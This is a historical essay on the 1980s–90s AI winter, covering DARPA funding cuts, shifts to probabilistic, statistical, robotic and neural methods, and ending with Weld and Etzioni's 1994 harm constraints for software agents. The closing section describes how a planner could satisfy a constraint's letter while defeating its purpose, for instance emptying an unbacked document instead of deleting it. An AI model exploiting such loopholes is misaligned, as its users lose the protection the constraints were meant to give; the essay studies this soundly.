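Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals, which included computers that could hold a conversation, translate between languages and interpret pictures. The American consortium that had paid for Cyc was breaking up by 1994, and Cyc moved to a private company that year. Lenat's plan for a program that would learn the rest of human knowledge by reading had not worked, partly, in Haigh's view, because nobody could build a single consistent knowledge base. The company still develops Cyc, which now has about 30 million rules.

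*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes what happened at DARPA. The agency commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, and they found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. Their account of people's motives depends a good deal on interviews given years later, so their budget figures are probably more reliable.

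Money was already short before anyone in charge at DARPA turned against AI. Stephen Squires, who ran the programme's work on new computer architectures, had hoped to spend $40 million in 1986. He got $24 million, because a new law to reduce the federal deficit had forced cuts. Spending on expert systems actually rose in these years, from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988. The cuts aimed at AI in particular came after November 1987, when Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. Roland and Shiman's figures show that AI then lost a larger share of its money than Strategic Computing as a whole (the rows overlap, so they do not add up):

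| Programme | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | under $31 million (1989) | over a third |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) | 42% |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $132 million (1988) | under $100 million (1990) | over 24% |

At the end of 1987 DARPA dropped the self-driving land vehicle. Research on such vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, and Schwartz raised the lab's budget. He also kept a battle-management program for the army, partly because the army was enthusiastic and would soon take it over.

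Schwartz moved what money he could from AI and the military applications to parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. A month after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a five-year programme to build machines that could perform a trillion operations a second. Roland and Shiman remark that it looked like a second phase of Strategic Computing "without the AI". In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase, which put machine intelligence under the general heading of software instead of giving it a level of its own, as the original plan had. DARPA never released the new plan or formally explained to Congress what had happened to the first one.

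Schank had predicted in 1984 that disappointed company presidents would complain to senior officials and turn the government against AI. Roland and Shiman attribute the pressure on AI funding to tight budgets, a Congress that wanted products, and DARPA officials who doubted the research itself. The slump in sales may have made AI easier to cut, but the commercial collapse and the government cuts seem to have had largely separate causes.

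### Jacob Schwartz

Schwartz came to DARPA from New York University, where he had worked on the design of parallel computers, so his own specialty gained from the cuts he made. He thought DARPA should back technologies that were already advancing quickly, and that Strategic Computing had struggled to advance ones that were not.

According to Roland and Shiman, he considered AI possible and promising in theory but nowhere near ready in practice. Computers were still too slow for the necessary algorithms and, more importantly, the existing algorithms did not scale up to large problems. He thought DARPA could not buy the missing ideas with a crash programme. He compared the search for AI to rowing to the moon, which people can reach, but not by putting more galley slaves at the oars.

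Before visiting Carnegie Mellon, Schwartz asked the researchers to show what they had achieved with their first three years of Strategic Computing money. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, two of the university's most distinguished professors, led a half-hour presentation that quantified the progress in speech recognition, navigation and language processing. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement, and when they asked what he meant, he said he "didn't see any new ideas". One researcher concluded that Schwartz would judge their work a failure whatever they did.

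Despite his rudeness, Schwartz was raising a real question. He seems to have wanted a reason to expect that the methods would still work on much harder problems, but the researchers had brought him evidence that the methods worked better than before. A speech program, for example, can recognize more words every year because its designers have faster computers and fix more mistakes, and these gains may stop well short of human ability.

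Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, even though expert systems were the kind of AI Schwartz liked least. Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition, where researchers were making progress on standard tests for comparing their programs. He also started programmes in machine learning and in neural modelling, which drew on neuroscience. Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects at DARPA, fought the cuts with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were operational or in prototype. His arguments had little effect on Schwartz but convinced Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had earlier pressed for even deeper cuts, to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

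McCarthy objected to Schwartz's ideas about how to do AI research. Schwartz had written a technical report, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, in 1986. *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987) replied to it the month after Schwartz took office. As McCarthy understood him, Schwartz wanted researchers to separate sharply defined problems from AI's confused goals and find exact algorithms for those problems. McCarthy thought this would not get them far, because too little of intelligence takes the form of solvable mathematical problems.

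His main example was chess. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and the number of positions soon becomes enormous. The alpha-beta method, which McCarthy had discovered in an early form in 1956, lets the program skip many of them. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw, then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move. It can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. The program skips the most positions when it examines the strongest moves first. If it orders the moves well enough, it has to look at only about the square root of the full number of positions, such as 1,000 instead of a million.

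A good move order comes partly from chess players' accumulated lore and partly from rules of thumb, such as first trying moves that worked in similar positions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had analysed alpha-beta in mathematical detail, but he assumed that the program tried moves in random order, presumably to keep the mathematics manageable. McCarthy thought this put the analysis "almost entirely beside the point". He gave chess as a case where AI had made progress without conventional mathematical discoveries.

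McCarthy also thought Schwartz had misjudged the main obstacle. Schwartz blamed combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. McCarthy thought the bigger problem was the lack of common sense he had written about in 1983. Both men criticized Mycin. They agreed, then, that existing programs lacked something fundamental, but disagreed about what it was and how to look for it.

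Later writers also say that in 1987 Schwartz thought superintelligent machines could quickly follow the first artificial intelligence and then overwhelm people. This account is second-hand and calls for some caution, but it is consistent with his reasons for cutting AI funding. He thought the field lacked the right ideas, but progress could still be fast once somebody found them. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough at an unknown date may well have more reason to worry than someone who expects slow, visible progress. If the attribution is right, one of the people who did most to cut American AI funding in the 1980s also believed something close to Good's argument. The new programmes he started at DARPA had nothing to do with controlling such machines.

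### What the New York Times printed

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how the New York Times covered AI between 1986 and 2016. They collected more than 3 million articles and picked out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each paragraph on how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a fixed list, which included lost jobs, military uses, lack of progress and loss of control over powerful AI systems.

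The share of articles that discussed AI fell as the winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and did not rise steeply until late 2009. Concern about lack of progress peaked in 1988, when one article described an industry going through a "retrenchment" because it had not delivered machines that could recognize objects or reason like a person. But over the whole period, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. The newspaper seems mostly to have lost interest in AI rather than become hostile to it. The ratio is hard to interpret beyond that, since raters could call a paragraph pessimistic whether the journalist expected AI to disappoint or to succeed and do harm.

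Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the thirty years, or about one for every 35 paragraphs. As a share of articles about AI, the concern was more than three times as common in the most recent years as in the 1980s. The number of articles about AI also grew greatly after 2009, so most of the 231 mentions probably come from the last few years of the study, and readers in the 1990s would have seen very few. The data begin in 1986, so the figure for the 1980s mostly covers years after the winter had started. Without a good figure for the boom, the study doesn't establish that the winter reduced the newspaper's coverage of the subject.

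The count of 231 mentions of loss of control is rough. Fast and Horvitz treated a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one of its three raters had marked it. They tested this rule on military uses by reading every paragraph that a rater had marked for that concern, and found that 81% expressed it. Requiring two votes removed all the false alarms but also 41% of the real cases. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The test did not include paragraphs that no rater had marked, so the count could also be missing some real mentions.

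With so few mentions, a handful of articles could change the result for any single year of the 1990s. The New York Times may also have differed from other newspapers. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in concern about loss of control in Reddit comments, but only for 2010 to 2015, so the comments can't show whether the Times was typical during the AI winter.

IBM's computer Deep Blue brought AI some publicity in 1997 by beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess was one of the topics most closely associated with AI in the newspaper's coverage between 1995 and 1999. An article published during the match reported that pundits were already calling it "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". Ten years earlier, McCarthy had complained that Hitech, a strong chess program, used more brute force than necessary. Among researchers, the winter continued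 despite the public interest in Deep Blue, and attendance at AI conferences kept falling for about two more years.

### When the winter ended

In *Between the Booms*, another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some of the people who stopped coming were probably not researchers. By 1984 the main American conference had started to feel like a trade show, and salespeople had less reason to attend once sales fell.

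Fewer new applications appeared as well. Senator counted the papers at an annual conference that began in 1989 and at first accepted only AI applications that were already in use. There were 30 in the first year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. The decline could partly reflect how strictly the organizers chose papers, but it fits the slump in commercial interest.

Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often phrases occur in a large collection of books, shows a longer decline. In the late 1980s "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases became much rarer during the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster. Haigh points out that by 2010 references to artificial intelligence were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and were still declining. These counts measure the phrase's popularity and exaggerate the decline in research, since many researchers had begun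 to call their work something else.

Writers choose different end dates for the winter partly because they have different measures in mind. An older version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dated it from 1987 to 1993. By 1993 Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project were over, so this date marks the end of the collapse in government programmes and sales, not necessarily the start of a recovery. Senator puts the end in the mid-1990s, when methods that learn from data were beginning to leave the laboratory. Other accounts give 2000, which is close to the low point in conference attendance. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, which fits the Ngram counts and the field's standing among computer scientists. Between 1995 and 2010, no one received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in AI.

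Universities got through the winter better than companies did. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors moved to other areas in large numbers. In 1988 a task force on the computer science curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas. The 1991 model curriculum that followed included it among ten subjects that every student should cover, though with just nine hours of lectures. Research grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs. Writing about superhuman machines in 1992 was presumably riskier for a student who needed a grant or a first job than for an established professor, who would have risked little more than embarrassment.

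The evidence for a winter also comes mostly from the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh adds that histories in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, so the field may have kept growing in other countries too.

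## What AI researchers worked on after the collapse, and what they called it

The researchers who stayed in AI needed something better than hand-written rules. Several alternatives existed before 1987, and some came from outside AI. They became easier to pursue during the winter, because fewer people now believed that rules were the answer. Most also let researchers make progress on one problem at a time, without a general theory of intelligence.

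### Probabilities instead of certainty scores

The garage program treats its conclusions as certain. Specialists are rarely certain, and some expert systems attached a confidence score to each conclusion. Haigh points out in *Communications of the ACM* that the programs calculated these scores from arbitrarily assigned rules. By the mid-1980s, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was developing an alternative called *Bayesian networks*, which he set out in a 1988 book. These networks connect variables by probabilities, which a program updates as evidence comes in.

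A very small network for the garage has two variables: whether the battery is flat and whether the headlights are dim. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cars that will not start have a flat battery. The headlights are dim in 90% of the cars with a flat battery and in 10% of the others. So 18 of the 20 cars with flat batteries have dim headlights, and so do 8 of the other 80. A mechanic who sees dim headlights must be looking at one of those 26 cars, and 18 of the 26 have a flat battery. The probability of a flat battery has risen from 20% to about 69%. With $F$ for a flat battery and $D$ for dim headlights, the calculation is

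$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(D \mid F)\,P(F) + P(D \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

If the headlights are bright, the same reasoning leaves 2 flat batteries among 74 cars, or about 3%.

An expert system might instead have the rule "if the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat, with confidence 0.7". For this garage the two methods agree. If the garage moves to a district with newer cars, where only 5 in 100 of the cars that will not start have a flat battery, the owner changes one number in the network, and the probability after seeing dim headlights drops to about 32%, but the rule still gives 0.7. The specialist who supplied that score had combined how common flat batteries are with how reliable a sign dim headlights are, so nobody can correct one without guessing at the other.

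Mycin's method of combining evidence could also count the same evidence twice. When two rules supported the same conclusion with scores $x$ and $y$, Mycin gave the conclusion a score of $x + y(1-x)$. If the garage adds a rule that dim dashboard lights also point to a flat battery with confidence 0.7, the two rules together give 0.91. But the headlights and dashboard lights draw on the same supply and nearly always dim together, so the mechanic learns almost nothing new from the second observation. The designer of a Bayesian network has to state which variables directly affect which others, and if the designer gets this right, the calculation avoids the double counting.

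Stuart Russell, whom Haigh quotes, compared Pearl's method to what George Boole had done for logic, and said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. The method was not in itself a retreat from general intelligence, but somebody still had to choose the variables. Pearl imagined that human experts would define the relationships in a model, as they had supplied the rules of expert systems. A garage network with no variable for floods would also get the flooded car wrong. Researchers could now handle uncertainty properly within one field, but they were no closer to a program that could identify which facts from outside the field mattered.

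### Language without understanding

In the 1970s many AI researchers believed that a program needed broad knowledge of the world to handle language. Haigh remembers a standard pair of examples from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not before it can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun phrase in the second. If this was right, researchers working on language also had to work on common sense.

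Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which began working on speech recognition in the 1970s, did not give its programs knowledge of the subjects people discussed. The programs used a large collection of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, then used these estimates to choose between words that sounded alike. Suppose a customer says "flat battery" on a bad telephone line, and the sound scores 0.5 as a match for "buttery" and 0.4 for "battery". In the collected text, "battery" follows "flat" once in 100 times and "buttery" once in 100,000. The program multiplies the two numbers for each word and gets 0.004 for "battery" and 0.000005 for "buttery". It picks "battery", which scores 800 times higher, without any information about cars.

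The method needed a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had digitized while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the group could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. DARPA's 1983 plan had called for a vocabulary of 10,000 words in real time. The cost of computing then fell quickly. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream parsing research, and by the end of the decade people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

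Jelinek joked that his systems improved every time he fired a linguist. The change mattered for general intelligence because it showed that a useful task could be done without the knowledge it had seemed to require. McCarthy's problem of common sense was still unsolved, but researchers could now build a working speech recognizer without solving it. Although ARPA had classed its own speech programme of the 1970s as AI, IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way. The people who changed AI research on language therefore had not claimed to be working on intelligence.

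### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, objected to the narrowing of the field. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he wrote in a 1991 paper that Haigh quotes, and he complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He proposed starting with much simpler creatures, such as insects, which move fluidly and cooperate on complex tasks despite their tiny brains. Shakey, a robot of the 1960s, had built a model of its surroundings from sensor input, worked out a plan within the model, and then tried to carry it out. Brooks argued that robots should instead achieve intelligent behaviour as insects do, by interacting with their surroundings as they go.

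Nils Nilsson spent part of a sabbatical in Brooks's laboratory in 1990–91 and developed a programming language there for robots that keep responding to what they sense. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his history of the field, illustrates it with a robot that kicks a football. In simplified form, the program is an ordered list:

1. If the ball is close and straight ahead, swing the foot.
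2. If the ball is close, turn to face it.
3. If the ball is straight ahead, move forward.
4. Otherwise, turn towards the ball.

The robot follows the first line whose condition is true, and it keeps checking every condition while it moves. If it drifts off course on its way to the ball, line 3's condition becomes false, so the robot follows line 4 and turns. Once it faces the ball again, it returns to line 3 and continues toward the ball. It needs no map of the pitch and no planned route that a gust of wind could make useless. The lines resemble an expert system's rules, but their conditions depend on what the robot senses at that moment, so it can recover from many disturbances nobody listed in advance.

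Brooks had a good case that working robots would expose problems that researchers could otherwise assume away. But a researcher who starts with insect-level intelligence is a long way from human-level AI and has little reason to write about machines beyond it. The approach also did best commercially in very limited tasks. By the early 2000s iRobot, which Brooks founded with his students, had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners, which followed walls and crossed floors. Sony introduced its robot dog, Aibo, in 1999, and university students programmed it to play in robot football leagues.

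### Neural networks outside AI

The fourth line of work, neural networks, was the closest to what Good had expected in 1965. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns, and by the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. Adding layers removed the limitation, but researchers then needed a way to adjust the weights in the middle, where many paths lead from the input to the output.

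In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized a way to train layered neural networks, called back-propagation. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. What the network learns is spread across all the weights, so nobody can read it as a rule.

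Psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers did much of the work of reviving neural networks, away from the leading AI laboratories. Nilsson records that people called it "connectionist" or "brain-style" computation to distinguish it from the older AI. It had its own conference from 1987. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in Reagan's missile defence programme.

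Historians disagree about how welcome neural networks were in the 1990s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes both neural networks and rule-based AI as approaches that had seemingly failed and gone out of academic fashion. Haigh, then a student at Manchester, remembers neural networks as new and exciting. In 1994 he helped write a profile of the university's AI group, in which two of the seven members worked on them. The group's professor, David Brée, told him that AI was mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. One British department is limited evidence, but Haigh's account seems more accurate for the middle of the decade. He agrees that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

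Their main success of the 1990s was in reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began this work in the mid-1980s with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes. In 1996 the computer manufacturer NCR built the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines.

### What counted as a result

AI researchers increasingly expected each other to report measurable results that others could check. In digit recognition, for example, there are only ten possible answers. A researcher can train a program on some of the images, test it on others it has never processed, and report the percentage it gets wrong. Anyone with the same images can repeat the test. If the program misreads 5% of the digits one year and 3% the next, it has improved, whether or not it resembles a brain. Speech researchers were already comparing programs in this way when Schwartz ran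 DARPA's computing office.

Researchers themselves also asked for better evidence. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, divided a research project into five stages and proposed criteria for judging the work at each. They wanted evaluation to explain how and why a method worked, so that its inventor would know what to try next and others could build on it. Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence What Works and What Doesn't?*, wrote that a field "ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress". He thought many people in AI shared this value, along with many of those who "patronize the field (in both senses)".

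The applications that won attention were often very specific. Swaine (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported from that year's main American conference on Clavier, a program that Lockheed used to pack aircraft parts into a curing oven. Lockheed's specialists had no general rules to give a knowledge engineer, but they remembered which loads had worked and which had not. Clavier used *case-based reasoning*, in which a program finds past cases similar to the new one and adapts what worked before. It saved Lockheed thousands of dollars a month. Carnegie Mellon presented a reading coach that listened to children read aloud. Swaine noted that it had an advantage over most speech recognizers because it had the text the child was supposed to be reading.

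These were sensible choices after the 1980s. Schank had admitted to promising what he could not deliver, and measuring error rates would have exposed that kind of promise early. The same standard made it hard to get credit for work that came without a test. The builders of Cyc, for example, planned to spend years writing down everyday knowledge, and for most of that time they would have had no good score to report. Solomonoff's equations about the growth of a community of artificial researchers were even harder to test, because none of those researchers existed. A referee who asked for experimental results would have found none, whether the paper predicted utopia or disaster.

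AI researchers knew that a high score on a bounded task is also weak evidence of general ability. In *AI growing up* (1998), James Allen described people who assume that a machine that plays excellent chess must be superintelligent, and who then feel they have to belittle the work to defend themselves against the "threat". He expected the same people to find nothing remarkable in a machine that understood language, although that would be a far harder achievement. He added that researchers could misjudge such things just as badly. His warning was sound for the chess programs of the time, but it also made talk of superintelligence easy to treat as a layman's mistake.

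Some publications still took up the broad questions. In November 1995 the Slovenian computing journal *Informatica* published *Mind <> Computer*, a special issue on whether two well-known critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and Terry Winograd, had been right. AI's own magazine also printed essays on the field's general direction. None of this suggests that editors were rejecting papers about superhuman machines. Researchers who had to show results every year may simply have written very few of them.

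### Dropping the name

Swaine wrote in 1994 that the phrase "artificial intelligence" had once "worked magic" with investors and customers but had since become "poison", so companies found it wise to hide their use of AI. On a conference panel, several successful software vendors said firmly that they did not advertise the AI in their products, though some admitted that knowing AI techniques gave them an edge over competitors. Someone from another firm that kept quiet about its methods asked whether this secrecy was damaging AI's reputation, and perhaps the funding of the academic research that the firms depended on.

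This is good evidence because the vendors were describing their own conduct at the time. Companies also gave old techniques new names. Haigh says that in the 1980s "expert system" could mean almost any program that applied rules to a complex process, and that in the 1990s the same basic idea was called "business logic".

The evidence that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" is weaker. John Markoff reported in the New York Times in 2005 that they had, but he was writing well after the worst years. Senator writes that funding proposals during AI winters avoid the term and use substitutes such as "machine intelligence", "automated cognition", "decision support" or "optimization". He is describing AI winters in general and cites no particular proposals. In 1995 the AAAI, the main American society for AI, titled a policy report *The Role of Intelligent Systems in the National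 Information Infrastructure*. The title ties the field to a popular government project, though "intelligent systems" does little to hide that the subject is AI.

Other groups kept the old name. Manchester had an "artificial intelligence research group" in 1994, and in 1997 Brooks took over a laboratory with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. One speaker in a discussion transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2020) recalled that people in the 1990s were talking about AI and machine learning again, "whether it's the same stuff or not". Neural-network researchers had a separate reason to prefer other labels. Haigh thinks that the winter had stigmatized "artificial intelligence", but also that these researchers felt more comfortable elsewhere because people committed to rule-based and logical methods dominated the AI societies. They might have stayed away from those societies even without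 a winter.

Senator counted how often the words "expert" and "knowledge" appeared in the titles of papers at the annual conference on AI applications:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

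The share of titles with "expert" fell from 29% in 1989–1991 to 20% in 1994–1996, and the share with "knowledge" fell from 18% to 8%. These are modest declines given how few papers there were. Comparing only 1989 with 1995 exaggerates the drop in "expert", from six titles out of 30 to one out of 17, because 1995 was an unusually low year. In 1996 the share was 22%, slightly higher than in 1989.

The change was clearer in the titles of research conference papers. Eight included "expert" in 1980 and nine did in 1982, but according to Senator, expert systems disappeared from the titles during the years in the table. He says case-based reasoning became very popular at this time, so many of the new titles probably described new methods. We cannot tell from word counts alone whether researchers had renamed their expert systems or stopped building them.

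### Retreat or variety

Haigh thinks AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks. Some of the new ideas were ambitious. In *genetic algorithms*, a program starts with many random candidate solutions, then repeatedly keeps the better ones, combines parts of them and makes small random changes. In the early 1990s Tom Ray, an ecologist, built a system called Tierra in which programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time and storage. There was plenty of material here for anyone who wanted to think about machines that design better machines. Menzies (2003) also judged the field favourably in *21st-Century AI*, writing that AI had many reasons to be proud even though "it wasn't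 always this way".

In 1996, Doyle and colleagues divided AI research into ten areas. General intelligence still had a place, but only as part of one area, cognitive modelling, which included building integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought. At the 1994 conference, where people were asking whether AI should pursue some grand goal, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon said in his keynote that the field needed a map. According to Swaine, Reddy wanted researchers to pool their efforts on large problems that the government was likely to fund, such as intelligent cruise control for every car, electronic tutors and software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf.

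Researchers who worked on practical applications did not necessarily lose interest in the larger questions. Horvitz won a prize for work that included traffic and healthcare systems. When he received it, he wrote that he had wondered for as long as he could remember how thinking arises in networks of neurons.

After Brooks's, the best-known complaint from inside the field was Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995). By then AI had moved from general problem-solving to what he called "performance programs", which are highly competent in one limited area. Nilsson wanted the field to return to its original aim and claimed it was already starting to. He expected the new general programs to use performance programs as tools, much as a person uses a calculator, so he did not think the specialized work had been wasted. His essay was the first article in AI Magazine's *Vol. 16 No. 2* (1995). Six of the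 other seven articles were about robots and robot competitions, including a robot that found its way around offices and a team of robots that collected rubbish.

Nilsson (2013), in the *Applications and Specializations* part of his history, writes that AI researchers mostly worked on puzzles, games and tightly controlled laboratory problems until about the early 1970s, then turned to problems of practical importance. Success with those problems encouraged them to split into subfields such as language processing and expert systems. Nilsson thus attributes specialization to success rather than to the winter, and Haigh's membership figures show the field growing at the time. The winter may have reinforced specialization, since Senator finds that research funding during that period tended to favour specific applications over general approaches.

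Nilsson's forecast of a return to general programs was premature at best. Around the end of the century, in a talk called *AI Rising*, he was still asking whether the lessons of the first fifty years were enough to produce human-level AI within the next fifty. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a research collection, the editors welcomed a significant increase in academic interest in the subject over the three years they had spent on the book. Their evidence included several small conference workshops on human-level intelligence, but they still described an "overwhelming dominance of narrow-AI".

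## How AI researchers wrote about safety in the 1990s

When AI researchers of the 1990s wrote about harm, they mostly meant something a particular program might do in ordinary use, such as deleting the wrong file or recommending the wrong treatment. They could define such dangers precisely and test for them, which suited the field's growing emphasis on measurable results.

The most ambitious attempt was *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, by Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington. It started from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, which in his stories outranks the duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also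 imagined a "softbot", or software robot, of the kind Etzioni's group was already building for the Unix operating system. Its owner tells it to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In both cases the machine does exactly what it was told, much like the magic wishes in Wiener's warning of 1964.

Weld and Etzioni asked four questions:

1. How should researchers formalize the rich but informal notion of harm?
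2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should it do when its goals conflict with the need to avoid harm?
4. When should it stop a person from harming herself?

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote "The First Law of Robotics" (1994) because, they said, society "will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers have some credible way to make them safe. In 1984, Waldrop had similarly advised the AI community to deal with the public's fears before they did damage. The difficulty of checking programs also made them harder to sell. In a report on work done between 1993 and 1995, the Federal Highway Administration called this difficulty one of the major factors slowing the acceptance of expert systems in transportation.

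### Harm as a limit on what a planner may do

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Weld and Etzioni considered giving it a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is. But the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. They also considered requiring a logical proof that each action was harmless, which would take far too much computation.

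"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, proposed a simple method for keeping software agents from causing harm, in which the user lists conditions that the agent must not upset. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its starting situation, that nobody else changes anything while it works, and that every action has a predictable result.

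Their stricter kind of constraint is called `dont-disturb`. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and $W_j$ the state after its $j$th action. Let $C\theta$ be a condition $C$ applied to something in particular, such as one named file. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every such $\theta$ and every $j$ from 1 to $n$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta,$$

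where $\models$ means that the condition holds in that state. In other words, whatever satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every step.

The agent is responsible only for damage it does itself. If the condition is that all of Gore's files are closed to other readers, the agent may not open any of them, but it need not close one that was already open. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can never contradict one another. They also never require the agent to prevent harm, so they leave out the second half of Asimov's law.

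Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. If there is a possible conflict, the planner has four options:

- It can *disavow* the effect if it was already true at the start, since the action then makes nothing worse.
- It can *confront* the effect if it occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances do not arise. A command to move a file may overwrite another file only if the two have the same name, for example, so the planner can first make sure that the name is free.
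- It can *evade* the harm by arranging for the condition to remain true in some other way.
- It can *refuse* to use the action and look for another.

Suppose the softbot's owner has told it that every file must exist on the disk or on a backup tape, and then orders it to bring disk use below 90%. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, but the file has no copy on tape, so deleting it would break the constraint. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it cannot confront it, because deleting a file removes it in all circumstances. It can evade the harm by copying paper.tex to tape first, which gives a safe two-step plan. If it cannot make the copy, it must refuse this action and look for something else to delete, such as a file that is already on tape. If the only way to free the space is to destroy files that have no backup, the softbot disobeys its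 owner.

Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how a constraint will change the whole search. It can speed up planning by ruling out some plans early, but it can also make the planner search much further for a safe plan, perhaps without ever stopping.

Some conditions matter only once the work is done. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress files, and its owner will not mind as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, `restore`, covers such cases. With $G$ as the goal and $W_n$ as the final state, it requires that

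$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta.$$

The last part lets the agent leave a file uncompressed if its owner asked for that. Safety therefore comes first, then orders, then tidiness. The planner first finds a safe plan and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if it chooses a method whose mess it cannot clean up when a cleaner method was available. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they studied, partly, they thought, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen can be undone.

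They made less progress on protecting people from themselves. An agent that tidied up after everyone might put things away while somebody was still using them. An agent that had to look for dangers everywhere might spend all its time doing that and refuse useful work. They also suspected users would find such an agent "extremely annoying".

### What the constraints could not catch

Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their formalization of Asimov's law was the right one, and they ended with a long list of open questions. They thought the biggest was how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete knowledge and that only the agent changes the world.

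Even if those assumptions hold, the constraint may not protect the document. Suppose the softbot can also empty a file, which erases the contents but leaves the file's name on the disk. If it empties paper.tex, the disk has more space and the constraint is satisfied because the file still exists, but the owner has lost the document. The owner can add a second constraint about contents, just as the garage in the earlier example can add a rule about floods. But a planner with more possible actions and a better search method could find more plans that satisfy the constraints but defeat their purpose, even without hostile intent.

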